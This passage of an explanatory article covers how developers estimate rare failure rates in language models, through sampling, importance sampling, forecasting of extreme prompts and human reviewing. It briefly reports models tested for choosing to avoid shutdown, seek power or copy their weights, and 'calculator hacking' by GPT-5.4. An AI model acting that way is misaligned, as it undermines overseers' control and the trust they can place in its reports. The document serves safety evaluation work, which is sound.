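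Ordinary prompts from public sources give better estimates. OpenAI tested its models on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 95% of the resulting estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the rate in real use. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but a bound of 0.3% based on such prompts is very approximate.

Real prompts can also give a misleading failure rate if the test setup differs from the real product. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, Williams and colleagues estimated from replayed conversations that calculator hacking would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, about a twentieth of the actual rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the two setups. If 1.7 per 100,000 was the true rate in the test setup, someone who read 8,500 of those outputs would have had about a 13% chance of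 seeing a case, compared with 95% at the actual rate.

### Reading more from risky topics

A developer can often guess where a serious failure is most likely. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations concern a mental health crisis, and the model gives dangerous advice in 1 in 500 of those and never elsewhere. The overall prevalence is 1 in 10,000, so a random sample of 3,000 outputs has only a 26% chance of containing a case. If the developer instead takes 1,500 outputs from crisis conversations and 1,500 from the rest, the chance rises to 95%.

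This is stratified sampling, in which the developer divides the conversations into groups, or strata, and chooses how many to read from each. The raw count then overstates the prevalence. To correct it, the developer multiplies the failure rate in each group by that group's share of real use and adds the results. If the reader finds 3 failures among the 1,500 crisis outputs and none in the others, the raw rate is 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, but the corrected estimate is:

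0.05 × (3 / 1,500) + 0.95 × (0 / 1,500) = 0.0001, or 0.01%

However, the corrected estimate is fragile because each ordinary output now represents 19 times as many real conversations as each crisis output. A single failure among the ordinary outputs would have raised the estimate from 0.01% to about 0.07%. The 1,500 clean ordinary outputs are also consistent with a prevalence of up to 0.2% in ordinary conversations, twice the limit for 3,000 clean ones.

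The guess about where failures occur can be wrong, too. If the model failed in 1 in 1,000 ordinary conversations and never in a crisis, the random sample would have a 94% chance of including a failure and the stratified sample 78%. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that nobody can choose the best groups in advance, because that would require knowing which outputs are faulty. It proposes dividing the outputs into groups, sampling more often within each group from those that a model scores as more likely to be faulty, and weighting the results to correct the estimate for the uneven sampling.

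A reader can also adjust which outputs she samples as she reads. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which tests ways of finding failures in models that write code, includes a method that takes more samples from groups with higher or more uncertain failure rates. Similarly, a reader could start with 100 outputs from each topic, then read more from the topics where she found problems. She should keep reading some outputs from every topic, because an unexpected failure could be in any of them.

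Even a huge random sample is too small to find very rare failures reliably. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that stratified sampling could help, but it would work only if the old conversations include some that can trigger these failures.

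## Can failures too rare to appear in the sample be estimated?

Suppose the shop model gives a customer someone else's address in 1 output in 100,000. If it answers a million questions a day, it will leak about ten addresses a day. A person who reads 3,000 outputs has only a 3% chance of seeing one of these leaks. If they see none, they can conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

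Researchers have two main ways to estimate the rate of a failure that doesn't appear in the sample. They can measure how close each prompt comes to producing the failure and extrapolate to a much larger number of prompts, or they can alter the model so that it fails often and correct the estimate for the alteration. Either method can get within a factor of ten of the true rate, but only for a failure that someone has already defined.

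### Forecasting the worst prompt

Anyone with access to a model's token probabilities can calculate how likely a sentence is without seeing the model write it. If the model begins the sentence 1 time in 1,000 and, once begun, completes it 1 time in 100, the sentence has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from such figures. For each query, they compute the elicitation probability p, the chance that the query produces a target behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they forecast how high p will get in a larger set. They first convert each p into a score:

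score = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, shows that under fairly general conditions these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises. The logarithm of that share then follows a straight line. For the score that 1 query in n exceeds:

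log(1/n) = a × score + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the small set, then put in a larger n. In terms of p, the line means that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the line puts the highest p at 1 in a million for 100 queries and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 queries. The exponent has gone from 6 to 5, so it keeps shrinking by a sixth:

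| Queries | Highest elicitation probability on the line |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3,000 |

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They computed the probability that Claude models would reply to each query with a particular harmful sentence. They then used the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

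The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. This means the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, so the method is usually roughly right but sometimes too far off to be useful. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, since they reassure the developer. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

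A model can word harmful advice in many ways, so one fixed sentence is a crude stand-in for it. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those with a telltale keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but 500 answers are too few to measure a probability much below 1 in 500, so this test covered an easier range of probabilities.

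They also tested 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned option in multiple-choice questions. The options included seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. A developer would need forecasts for the questions where no prompt in the small set had raised the probability above 0.5. On those questions the error was 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

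These forecasts all cover at most about three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue further but lacked the resources to check. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source. If users start asking for new things after release, or attackers adapt, the line will no longer fit their queries.

### Making the failure common and correcting for it

The alternative is importance sampling. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes output y, and q(y) the probability that an altered, more failure-prone model writes it. Let h(y) be 1 if y contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. Summing over all possible outputs:

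failure rate = Σ p(y) × h(y) = Σ q(y) × [p(y) / q(y)] × h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs in which each failure counts as p(y)/q(y) instead of 1. So a developer can sample from the altered model, add up these weights for the failures, and divide by the number of outputs. This works as long as the altered model can produce every failure that the original can.

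Suppose staff alter the shop model so that it leaks an address in 1 output in 10 instead of 1 in 100,000, and that the change makes every leaking output 10,000 times as likely. Each leak then has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 100 leaks, which gives:

100 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Chance would typically move this estimate by about 10%. To get 100 leaks from the original model, the staff would have to generate 10 million outputs.

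In practice, no alteration makes every failure more likely by the same factor. Suppose that half of the original model's leaks state the address outright and the other half put it in a draft letter. The altered model states addresses in nearly 10% of its outputs but writes leaking letters in only 0.01%. A stated address now has a weight of about 0.00005, and a leaking letter has one of 0.05. About 90% of samples of 1,000 contain no such letter and give an estimate of about 1 in 200,000, half the true rate. A sample with one letter gives 5.5 in 100,000, more than five times the true rate. The average over many samples would be correct, but the developer has only one sample, which most likely contains no evidence that the letters exist.

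Yang, Mittal and colleagues call this problem under-coverage in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026). Long answers make unstable weights more likely, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

### From single tokens to harmful answers

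Early work on this problem in language models dealt with much simpler failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, fed random strings of tokens to tiny models of one to four layers and asked how often a model would rank a given token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model more than 4 billion times per type of input to get the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find anything.

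Wu and Hilton's models always chose the most probable token, so only the input was random. Their importance sampling searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. It beat methods that fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated into its tail, and those beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation because searching is sometimes infeasible. If a model scrambled its input with a secure hash function, nobody could find an input that led to a chosen output, but that output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a newer method that works on internal activity, and finds that the ranking of methods depends on how one counts the computation each one uses.

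Angell and colleagues, who had found harmful answers from apparently safe models by sampling repeatedly, applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made their altered model by activation steering, adding a vector to the original model's internal activity as it wrote. The vector was a multiple of the difference between the model's average activity on harmful examples and on harmless ones. To keep the importance weights stable, they either blended the steered model's predictions with the original's or used the steered model for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest.

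Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, so they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 outputs. But they checked the estimates against only 10,000 ordinary outputs per request, which would contain one harmful answer on average at that rate. The method also produced much smaller estimates, which 10,000 outputs cannot confirm. One was about 1 in a million, for a request to Phi-4 about spreading xenophobia (a rewording raised this to 19%).

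Yang and colleagues tested estimates of rarer events against more reliable reference values. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often and limited how far it could drift from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, such as a particular token appearing, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the training. After training, 128 outputs from GPT-2 gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability 95% of the time. They used small models, with at most 2.6 billion parameters, because testing a method on hundreds of rare events takes so much sampling.

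These corrections need p(y), which people outside the company often cannot get. Other methods split a rare event into steps. If 1 answer in 10 is slightly bad, 1 in 10 of those is worse, and so on for five steps, the worst kind has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and each step is common enough to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that the tester can only query, and collects example prompts and responses at each level of severity. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) does something similar with half-written answers, copying some and discarding others while keeping the expected total probability the same. However, a method that uses levels of severity needs a score for near misses, and checking whether an answer contains the address doesn't provide one.

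### Are the rare outputs like the real ones?

If the altered model's failures don't resemble the original's, the estimate is less accurate, and anyone who reads them to learn what the failure looks like is misled. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured the resemblance directly in *PosteriorBench*. They used a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short answers to each of 20 real prompts, a billion in total. They labelled the answers for seven behaviours that a text search can detect, including swearing, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. The model mentioned a goblin in about 1 in 42,000 answers to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged", and in about 1 in 1,300 answers to a request involving Godzilla.

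From these data they built 21 tasks, with behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. Each method had to build a sampler that showed the behaviour at least 10% of the time. Let p_S(y) be the probability of y among the original model's examples of the behaviour, and q_S(y) its probability among the sampler's. Xun and colleagues scored each sampler on two averages, both of which are 0 for a perfect sampler:

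- Coverage: the average of log(p_S(y) / q_S(y)) over the original model's examples. It is high if the sampler seldom produces some real forms of the behaviour, like the leaking letters.
- Realism: the average of log(q_S(y) / p_S(y)) over the sampler's examples. It is high if the sampler produces examples that the original would hardly ever write.

No method gave accurate results with little compute. Writing a system prompt or steering the model took little compute, but the results stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. The simplest training method, fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour, caught up after about a million runs and kept improving. Five more elaborate training methods from earlier research did no better than fine-tuning with the same compute, apart from one difference too small to be meaningful.

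The baseline's drawback is that when a failure occurs once in 100,000 outputs, finding each real example takes about 100,000 ordinary outputs. A developer who has collected 100 examples already knows the rate to within about 10% and hardly needs importance sampling to estimate it.

The problems behind the poor scores were visible in the text. One task called for an explanation of "get sandbagged" that included swearing. The fine-tuned model gave a plausible definition with a swear word in it, much as the original model occasionally did, while the steered model produced gibberish with a swear word in it.

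This is hard to reconcile with Angell and colleagues' good results from steering. Xun and colleagues found that steering's failures depended more on the behaviour than on how rare it was, so steering may suit a broad trait such as harmfulness better than a verbal habit. They also found that blending with the original model, as Angell and colleagues did, improved every method they tried it on. Small models and short answers don't explain the problem. Prompting and steering also scored badly on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and every method did worse on two behaviours that needed a model as judge, one of which was encouraging suicide.

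### Searching for the prompts as well

Estimating how often one prompt leads to a failure doesn't show which prompts to test. The nonprofit research lab Transluce trains models to find them. According to a summary of its 2025 work *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* on *3b1b Talent*, the recruitment page of the maths video channel 3Blue1Brown, these models learn to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in plain language. The search is guided by the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit the description. A high value therefore shows that a problem exists, but a low one doesn't show that the model is safe. The search found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm.

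Transluce later used automated searches to build *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd or harmful behaviour in six open models, with over 175,000 transcripts. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. To estimate how often each pattern occurs, Transluce sampled many new responses to its prompts. Some patterns appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them.

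### What people add by reading

Jones and colleagues had to define a failure in advance with a sentence or a keyword, Xun and colleagues with a text pattern, and Transluce with a written description. None of these methods would have found the goblins in ChatGPT's outputs before someone thought to look for them. Bulk reading doesn't require a definition, so it can find failures that the other methods can then measure.

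One technique makes rare behaviour more common without requiring anyone to specify it in advance. Goodfire, an interpretability company, compares the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before and after post-training, and exaggerates the difference. Side effects of the training that would seldom appear in normal outputs should then appear more often, where people can find them by reading in bulk. Once a reader has defined a failure, the developer could in principle use p(y)/q(y) to estimate its normal rate, with the same risk of under-coverage.

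People also need to check the grader, because importance sampling is very sensitive to false alarms. In the example where the altered shop model leaks an address in 1 output in 10, the 900 harmless outputs in a sample of 1,000 each have a weight of about 1.1, while each real leak has a weight of 0.0001. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless output, the estimate rises from 1 in 100,000 to more than 1 in 1,000. Missing ten real leaks would lower the estimate by only 10%. A person can read the hundred or so flagged outputs in under two hours, and should start with those with the largest weights.

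An automated search makes grading errors more likely, since it tends to find outputs that the definition wrongly includes. Chowdhury and colleagues' first grader for self-harm counted "applying ice to skin" as harmful advice. People labelled the transcripts the search found, and a model rewrote the grader's instructions wherever its labels differed from theirs. The researchers repeated this until the labels consistently matched.

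A reader can also tell whether a prompt looks like something a customer would write. In one WeirdChat prompt, a user asks how to clean grout, and a model called Inkling suggested "a slow, intimate session". The user had mentioned being on hands and knees and "getting so dirty", details the search may well have favoured because they triggered this response. Anthropic also advises caution about frequencies from its own automated search, because that search looked for interesting failures and often tailored the details to particular models. It suggests asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside a test. If a prompt produces a failure 1% of the time but only 1 user in 100,000 sends anything like it, the failure occurs about once in 10 million conversations.

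## How well do people spot failures after hours of reading?

A developer has to assume some recall for the reader, such as 80%, to work out how many outputs to read. The reader's actual recall probably depends on how long they have been reading, how rare the failures are and how convincing the text is. There seems to be no published study of how recall changes while someone skims model outputs for hours. The available evidence comes from studies of people who watched for radar signals, searched X-rays and legal files, or checked small numbers of AI answers.

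### Does attention fade?

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his clock test, people watched a hand that moved in regular steps and had to report an occasional double step. Their performance fell clearly after the first half hour, and later researchers have seen this "vigilance decrement" in many other tasks. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the research since Mackworth's first major study in 1948 in *The vigilance decrement*. The decline usually sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

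A tired reader may catch fewer failures because she can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones as well, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. Or she may tell them apart as well as before but want stronger evidence before she reports anything, which is a stricter criterion. Her false alarms help to separate the two. Sensitivity, written d′, is:

d′ = z(share of failures caught) − z(share of sound outputs wrongly flagged)

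Here z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Suppose a reader's recall falls from 80% to 60%:

| | Failures caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half hour | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 3% | 2.1 |
| Later, with lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.5 |

Reminding a reader to note even minor doubts may help if her criterion has become stricter, because she still has doubts but has stopped writing them down. If she has lost sensitivity instead, she needs a rest.

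Psychologists have argued since the early 1960s about which change explains the decrement. Reviews in the 1970s mostly blamed a stricter criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis then found lower sensitivity in the vast majority of 138 experimental conditions, with a fairly large average effect of 0.71. Klein and Feltmate report that researchers have recently challenged that explanation too, partly because many of the experiments produced very few false alarms. Another possibility is that people stop paying attention for a while.

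Mackworth's signals disappeared almost at once, whereas an output stays on the screen until the reader moves on. This difference could matter, because the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that detection does not decline over time when signals stay in view. But someone who skims quickly only glances at each line, so skimming is probably closer to watching a radar screen than careful reading is.

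Like a written output, an X-ray stays in view while someone reads it. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, analysed more than 170,000 cases that seven readers at one English centre had examined over four years. The rate at which readers called women back for more tests was 2.3% higher in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. The readers' behaviour changed quite quickly, but this doesn't show whether they found more cancers after a break or were just more cautious.

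The closest evidence for text comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the three also began to give longer runs of identical labels, which may mean they were paying less attention.

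Factors other than tiredness could also have lowered agreement in the later batches. The labelling took about ten weeks, and those batches coincided with deadlines and tests. The students also spread them over more days, and they agreed much less on tweets they had labelled more than a day apart (0.65) than on those they had all labelled within a minute (0.98). Working faster was not associated with lower agreement. Agreement measures how consistent the labels were, not how many were wrong.

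### Rare failures are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to this low-prevalence effect in 2005. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in an artificial baggage-screening task missed four times as large a share of the targets when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when these appear in 10% of images or fewer.

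Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), researchers added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases together. Expert readers missed as many as 30% of the cancers in normal work, a much higher percentage than in the later review. The images were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gap, but the radiologists may have tried harder in the later review because it was obviously a study.

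*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that its task may have been too easy. If so, a reader of the shop model's outputs would probably notice an answer in the wrong language, no matter how rare, but could easily miss one false refund in 1,000 polite and accurate answers.

Radiologists know what a tumour looks like, whereas a bulk reader is looking for anything odd. She might note something minor in one output out of ten, so she regularly has something to report. These minor finds may not keep her alert to rare, serious failures. When Wolfe and colleagues added common targets to a laboratory search for rare ones, people found no more of the rare ones. A reader who has noted many gushing openings may feel observant and still miss a serious failure like the refund.

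### How much do readers think they have found?

A reader knows which failures she found but not how many she missed, so she can easily overestimate the share she found. Lawyers made this mistake in a 1985 study. Blair and Maron, in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested a search system that held about 350,000 pages. The system retrieved less than 20% of the documents relevant to a particular search, but the lawyers believed they were getting more than 75% (Blair, *Full Text Retrieval*, 1986). A reader who has found 20 failures and thinks they are 75% of the total will expect about 7 more, but if they are only 20%, there are 80 more.

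The low recall in that study came from searching for words, so the finding applies most directly to someone who searches thousands of outputs for "wonderful question" and assumes she has found all the flattery. The searchers' overconfidence probably extends beyond word searches. Blair and Maron could measure that overconfidence only because they estimated recall by statistical sampling and had the documents judged blind. A developer can do something similar by having a second person read a random sample of the outputs that the first reader passed.

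Reviewing documents with the help of software can work better than reading every one. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, used data from a 2009 research exercise on legal documents. Two teams that combined human judgment with software had higher recall and precision than the official assessors could have achieved by reading the whole collection. Because those teams knew which topics they were looking for, the result supports using software to find more examples of an already defined failure, but it provides little evidence about noticing a new one.

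### Errors in fluent text

Checking an AI answer is hard even when the answer is short and the reader knows it may be wrong. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people, most of them professionals who regularly made decisions at work, to judge 15 answers to reasoning questions. GPT-5 wrote the answers, and the researchers changed the conclusions of seven to make them wrong. They left the reasoning before each conclusion intact, so a careful reader could have noticed that the conclusion didn't follow.

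Participants correctly judged an estimated 25% of the short wrong answers, 54% of the medium ones and 31% of the long ones. Random guessing would have given 50%. They correctly judged 71% to 81% of the correct answers, so they generally tended to believe the model. The effect of length is less certain. The longest answer had only 150 words, the margins of error were wide, and with seven wrong answers divided among three lengths, one difficult question could have changed the results substantially.

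Specialists also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ratings. They often seemed to sense a problem without acting on it. They agreed less with the wrong ratings than with the correct ones, but revised their own ratings only slightly more often after seeing a wrong one (21%) than a correct one (17%). OpenAI's testers similarly felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. Readers therefore need somewhere to record doubts they can't yet justify.

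In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians edited AI summaries of medical text. They removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that contained invented information, and 56% when software highlighted possible problems. Both rates are discouraging because the clinicians' task was to correct the text, but a sample of three is weak evidence about clinicians in general.

Omissions can be particularly hard to see. If the shop model explains how to return a coat but leaves out the 30-day deadline, every sentence is true and nothing on the screen looks wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects published figures on how well people find omissions in clinical text. Clinicians in the CARE study found about half of the omissions with the source document beside them. In another study, twelve radiologists looking for missing words found 62% of them on average, but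 individual results ranged from 42% to 92%. One reader's recall may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

Fox and colleagues also tested models as judges of clinical notes. Judges comparing a flawed note with its correct version were close to chance when the flaw was an omission but did well when it was an added or altered fact. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. A person could use the same method with the shop's refund policy. It would be too slow for 3,000 outputs but practical for the 50 or so where a missing fact could do the most harm.

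These studies looked at errors in facts and reasoning. A reader doesn't need to check facts to notice that a model keeps praising people, so she could catch a much larger share of changes in tone. She could catch a smaller share of wrong facts than people did in these studies, because she spends less time on each output and may have nothing to check it against. In *Plausibility as Failure*, people who evaluated chatbots' answers reported overwhelming mental strain from verifying them.

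### Breaks, rotation and reading order

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call that interrupted the task, or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Nobody has established the best session length for reading outputs, but half an hour is a reasonable starting point because the decline usually begins about then.

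At a minute per output, 3,000 outputs would take 100 half-hour sessions. Ten readers each doing two sessions a day could finish in a week. This rotation gives everyone plenty of rest, but there is little evidence on whether changing readers helps in other ways. Since each reader sees only 300 outputs, someone has to compare the readers' notes to find habits that recur in the outputs. Readers shouldn't look at each other's notes until they have finished their own outputs.

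Two people who read the same outputs should see them in different orders. When Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did their study, pairs of readers in England examined digital mammograms in the same order, so both could be tired when they reached the same cases. The researchers wanted to know whether different orders would help. Their results don't settle that question, but shuffling the outputs separately for each reader takes a developer almost no effort.

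### Planted failures

A developer can measure a reader's recall by hiding known failures among the outputs. If staff plant 20 and she finds 14, her measured recall for that kind of failure is 70%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. If they plant 100 and she finds 70, the range narrows to 60–79%. If she also found 7 real failures of the same kind, there were probably about 10 in the sample. Staff need to exclude the planted failures when they estimate prevalence.

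Spreading the planted failures across the day would also show whether her recall falls as she reads, which the research has not measured directly. This would take little effort. A developer could plant faulty outputs from earlier versions of the model, or ask a colleague to add a false refund to an otherwise good answer.

The measured recall applies only to failures like the planted ones. Bulk reading is supposed to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, and nobody can plant those. To test AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and acknowledges that it is unknown how their mix compares with the errors in real papers. If too many failures are planted, such as one in every five outputs, failures are no longer rare and the reader will probably catch a larger share of them than in normal work. Evans and colleagues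 added their cases slowly for this reason.

Planting failures does not reliably make people better at finding real ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one worked. They inserted short bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no better than having two people screen each case.

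*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested how feedback affected 290 users of a medical labelling app. They looked for cancerous cells in a main set of images, 20% of which showed one, and got immediate feedback on other images mixed in with these. When half of the feedback images showed a cancerous cell, instead of 20%, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the main set but raised more false alarms. A bulk reader could begin each session with ten outputs, five of them faulty, and see the answers straight away. She might then report more harmless outputs, but a colleague can check those fairly quickly, whereas nobody will check the failures she misses.

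### What two readers can estimate

If two people read the same outputs separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many failures both of them missed. Suppose Ana finds 20 failures and Ben finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. Ben found half of Ana's failures. If he finds half of all failures, his 15 imply a total of 30:

estimated total = Ana's failures × Ben's failures / shared failures = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

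Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different failures, so they probably missed about 5.

Someone needs to confirm the failures first, because Ana's false alarms would make Ben seem to have missed more than he did. The estimate is also rough when the numbers are this small. If they shared 7 failures instead of 10, the estimate would be 43, and if they shared 13, it would be 23.

The more serious problem is that the formula assumes Ben is as likely to find a failure that Ana missed as one that she found, but failures that one person misses tend to be hard for the other as well. Suppose the sample contains 20 obvious failures and 20 subtle ones, and each reader has a 90% chance of catching each obvious failure and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. Each reader finds 20 on average, and about 16 of those are the same. The formula then estimates a total of about 24 failures. Together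 they have found nearly that many, so they would conclude that they had missed almost none, even though they had missed about 16 of the 40.

AI reviewers can also all miss the same failures. In Litvak's test, the best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together found 93. The 7 they all missed were omissions. An estimate of total failures based on the overlap between readers' findings leaves out those that no reader is able to notice, so two colleagues with similar training should treat their estimate as a minimum. Pairing people with different backgrounds, such as an engineer and someone who handles customer complaints, would help. But if they specialise too much, with one noting only tone and the other only facts, they will find very few of the same failures and the estimate will be too high.

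The readers should work alone. Having two people search together was one of the remedies that failed for Wolfe and colleagues. And a failure that only one person reports still deserves a look, because majority voting can make recall worse. In a laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues analysed, students missed an average of 51% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the images showed one. Taking the majority view of seven students increased the misses. If each person has a 49% chance of catching a failure, the chance that at least two out of three catch it is:

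0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 48.5%

If a developer instead follows up anything that at least one of the three readers reports, the chance of catching a failure rises to 87%, assuming they miss things independently. Readers can also say how sure they are. In the field experiment, with feedback images that matched the main set, the majority view of nine people missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The researchers also asked people for the probability that each cell was cancerous, adjusted the answers for each person, and averaged them. These averages were too low, and correcting them reduced the misses to about 9%.

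### Reading disturbing material

Some of the most important outputs to read are unpleasant, such as replies to people who are thinking about suicide or who want to hurt someone. Content moderators, who do similar work, have reported lasting distress. Choosing outputs by risk exposes readers to more of them. In the earlier stratified sampling example, it raised the number of crisis conversations in a sample of 3,000 from about 150 to 1,500.

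Some measures against tiredness can add to readers' distress. When outputs are shuffled, a reader may go without warning from a question about a lost parcel to a description of self-harm. It is kinder to keep such material in separate sessions, tell readers what is coming and let them decline without explaining why. They should also have access to counselling, and nobody should plant graphic failures just to test how many they catch.

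Rotating readers limits how much of this material each person reads but exposes more people to it. A developer can reduce the total exposure by having software sort the outputs first, so that people don't read 40 nearly identical descriptions of violence to confirm one failure. If the developer relies on the same few volunteers, one of them who has read hundreds of conversations about suicide may stop reacting to a reply that would alarm a new reader, so a second person should read a sample of what the volunteers pass.

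## Does replaying real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Reviewers can find only the failures that their prompts bring out. Deployment simulation takes prompts from real conversations, gives them to the unreleased model, and uses the share of bad answers to forecast the rate after release. In June 2026, Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts with how OpenAI's models behaved after release. The forecasts were usually right about the direction of large changes, and half were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better on average than assuming nothing would change.

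### From an old conversation to a forecast

A customer might ask the shop model whether she can return a coat, get a long answer about delivery times, and write back, "That isn't what I asked." The developer keeps the conversation up to and including her complaint, deletes the old model's reply to it, and has the new model answer instead. Someone inventing test prompts might never think of that irritated second message.

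The full procedure has five steps:

1. Staff choose a product to simulate, such as ChatGPT. Software picks user messages at random from recent conversations and keeps everything that came before each one.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response, in a setup as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
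4. Staff add any important new kind to their list, settle the instructions for each grader, and run the graders. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After the release, staff run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and report how far off the forecasts were.

Models do nearly all the reading. In the study, GPT-5 Thinking graded every response. People chose the behaviours to track and decided how to measure them. Any new behaviour the audit found had to pass an independent review against a written rubric, but Williams and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers were people. The procedure doesn't require anyone to read a batch of ordinary responses.

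Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the forecasts then predict how often the graders will flag a behaviour. If a grader misses half of all harassment in both samples, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

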